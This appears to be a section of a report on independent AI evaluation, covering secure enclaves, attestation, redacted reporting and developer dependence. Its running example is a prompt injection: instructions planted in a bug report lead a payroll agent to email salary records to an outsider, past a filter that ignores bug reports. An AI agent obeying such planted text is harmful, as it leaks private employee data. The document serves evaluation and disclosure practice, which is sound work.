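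Documents help most in this case. They might show that the filter checks the text of bug reports but not their attachments, so the evaluator would try attachments next. The server can block downloads, but people can still remember what they read. Documents may also describe the intended design rather than what the product does, as the bug in Claude Code's memory showed.

An evaluator working on the developer's premises could switch off the filter and repeat the attack, or ask an engineer why attachments bypass it. The documents needn't leave the building. But the evaluator writes its tests on the developer's machines, and a small organisation can't send staff to every developer.

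Testing the product and reading a few documents are probably enough to answer most questions about a configuration. Working on site is worth the trouble when the evaluator has to alter a private scaffold, and using protected hardware is worth it when the tests or the model are too sensitive to hand over to the other side.

### How protected hardware works

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Attestation is a signed record of the software the enclave loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how they work together:

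1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it.
3. The system computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
4. The chip signs a report of the hashes. The report includes a random number from the person requesting it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
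5. The developer and evaluator each compare the hashes with those of software they trust. They send in the model and the tests only if everything matches.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what it does. To find that out, someone has to inspect the source code, rebuild the program from it and check that the resulting file is identical to the hashed one.

Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. According to OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated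 the tests, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). An earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024, used only public material.

Each side has to approve the other's code before it runs, but the code may contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let a party black out sections if software confirms that the hidden sections call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. A scaffold would be harder to hide this way because it calls tools, and many tools send data out. The payroll agent would probably need simulated email and a simulated bug tracker inside the enclave.

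The evaluators in the pilot had to trust Google less than they would with an ordinary interface, but they still had to trust it. Google didn't rebuild the model's software from open libraries, which Trask and colleagues considered too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted that outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against its users. Here Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report.

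*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using enclaves to study a model's internal computations. A standard interface would give evaluators signals from inside the model without the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much they could take out. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

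How much protection slows a model down depends on what the evaluator does. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Protection added 6.7% to running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when a tool copied out the model's internal activations. Most of the difference came from a slower running mode the tool required, in which the main processor and the GPU exchange many more encrypted messages. The figures come from a company that sells enclave services, but other work also found small slowdowns in ordinary use. The checks in *OpenPcc* (2026), a system for private use of language models, added a single-digit percentage to the model's computing time, in addition to the overhead of the protected hardware.

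Other setups cost far more. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a small model in an enclave without a GPU for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Protected GPUs also slow down when they repeatedly load different models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) measured throughput 45% to 70% higher in that situation with protection off. An evaluator who keeps switching between a shipped model and its helpful-only version on one GPU might therefore notice a slowdown, while one who changes only the system prompt would not.

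An evaluator could also use an enclave to get answers about a prompt without seeing it. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an open-source language model that runs agreed commands over private data inside an enclave. An evaluator might use something similar to check whether a prompt tells the agent to refuse questions about pathogens. A hundred yes-or-no answers reveal at most 100 bits, about as much as 12 characters of ordinary computer text, though one of those bits might be what an attacker wants to know. The auditing model could make mistakes or follow an instruction in the prompt it is checking.

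### Whether customers get the tested configuration

Attesting a test proves only what ran during the test. To show that customers get the system that was tested, the developer would have to run the product in an enclave too. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for this. After the audit, the enclave publishes a record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later sends a request, a second enclave checks its model's hash against the audited one and runs only if they match. The customer receives a signed record linking the model, the audit result, the request and the reply.

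Their prototype covers only the model, but a developer could hash the system prompt, tool descriptions and inference-time settings in the same way. An evaluator who had read those documents could compute their hashes and compare them with the product's hashes. Attestation could therefore, in principle, prove that customers use the disclosed configuration, at least for the parts that run inside the enclave.

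Attestation would leave out much of an agent's configuration. The repository's server controls whether the payroll agent's access token allows writing, so attestation of the agent's software wouldn't cover that permission. It may also miss a coding scaffold, which often runs on the customer's own computer, although the evaluator can hash the package that customers download. Many prompts contain details that change, such as the date or the user's name, so the developer would have to hash the fixed text separately to get the same result for each request. Attestation also can't show whether a description is right. In the Claude Code case, it would have confirmed that customers were running a particular version without revealing the bug in it.

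MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* mentions several proposals for attested evaluations and deployments, but a developer could do something simpler now. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. A product could display a similar identifier for its whole configuration. Customers would have to trust the developer that the identifier is accurate, but an evaluator with an ordinary account could rerun some of its tests and look for differences in the results.

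### What the report may say

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by members of the International Network, recommends openness by default. The details it recommends reporting, such as the version, settings and prompts, largely overlap with the lists from OpenAI and the International Network. It also calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. It advises withholding hazardous test material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. Evaluators can instead describe how they built the dataset or give harmless examples.

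Under the guidance, the public gets enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive detail, and the developer may need to know the exact vulnerability. The guidance mainly covers secrets in the test and gives little coverage to a developer's trade secrets. An evaluator that can't publish a confidential system prompt could publish the prompt's version, date and hash with a short description.

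Suppose the evaluator's full finding on the payroll agent includes the exact wording of the planted instructions and the names of the tools involved. A redacted version could read:

> Version 4.2 of the agent, at its default settings, emailed salary records to an outside address in 24 of 200 trials (12%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 17%) after reading instructions that a stranger had planted in a bug report. The input filter did not check bug reports. This report omits the instructions and the tool names.

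This preserves the finding. A customer could disconnect the public bug tracker or take away the agent's email tool, and a reader knows how often the attack worked and on which version. The following version empties it:

> In some trials, the agent handled external content in an unintended way. The developer has received the details.

It is accurate, but a customer couldn't tell that salary records were at risk or what to disconnect. A reader also couldn't tell whether "some" meant one trial or 150.

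Attackers can still learn from the better version that the filter ignores bug reports. The evaluator should therefore give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing, with a deadline agreed in advance. Without a deadline, the developer could delay the report by not fixing it.

### Staff time, delay and dependence

Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle to double-blind tests is now the work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing cost. Simpler disclosures also take staff time. An engineer who needs two days to clean a configuration that changes every week spends 40% of their time on it. A developer that keeps credentials and customer data out of its prompts avoids much of this work.

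Delays hurt short tests most. If approval takes five business days, an evaluator with 20 business days loses a quarter of its time. SecureBio, which had four days with Astra, would have run out of time before reading anything. Developers and evaluators can sign agreements and complete security checks before a model is ready, leaving only the documents to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. To close that gap, each side would need to do some of this preparation.

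The evaluator also depends on the developer at every stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access is still at the developer's discretion. The developer usually chooses the documents, cleans them and runs the server that holds them. Even with an enclave, whichever party launches it can switch it off. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements, because a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away. They also warn that a badly designed legal requirement could give evaluators too much power and put the model's security at risk.

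One proposed alternative is a neutral intermediary that sees both the configuration and the tests, and passes the developer and the evaluator only what each needs. It could check that the disclosed configuration matches the product and keep the tests from the developer. But developers would have to give up some control over the process, and a single leak from the intermediary could expose both the configuration and the tests.
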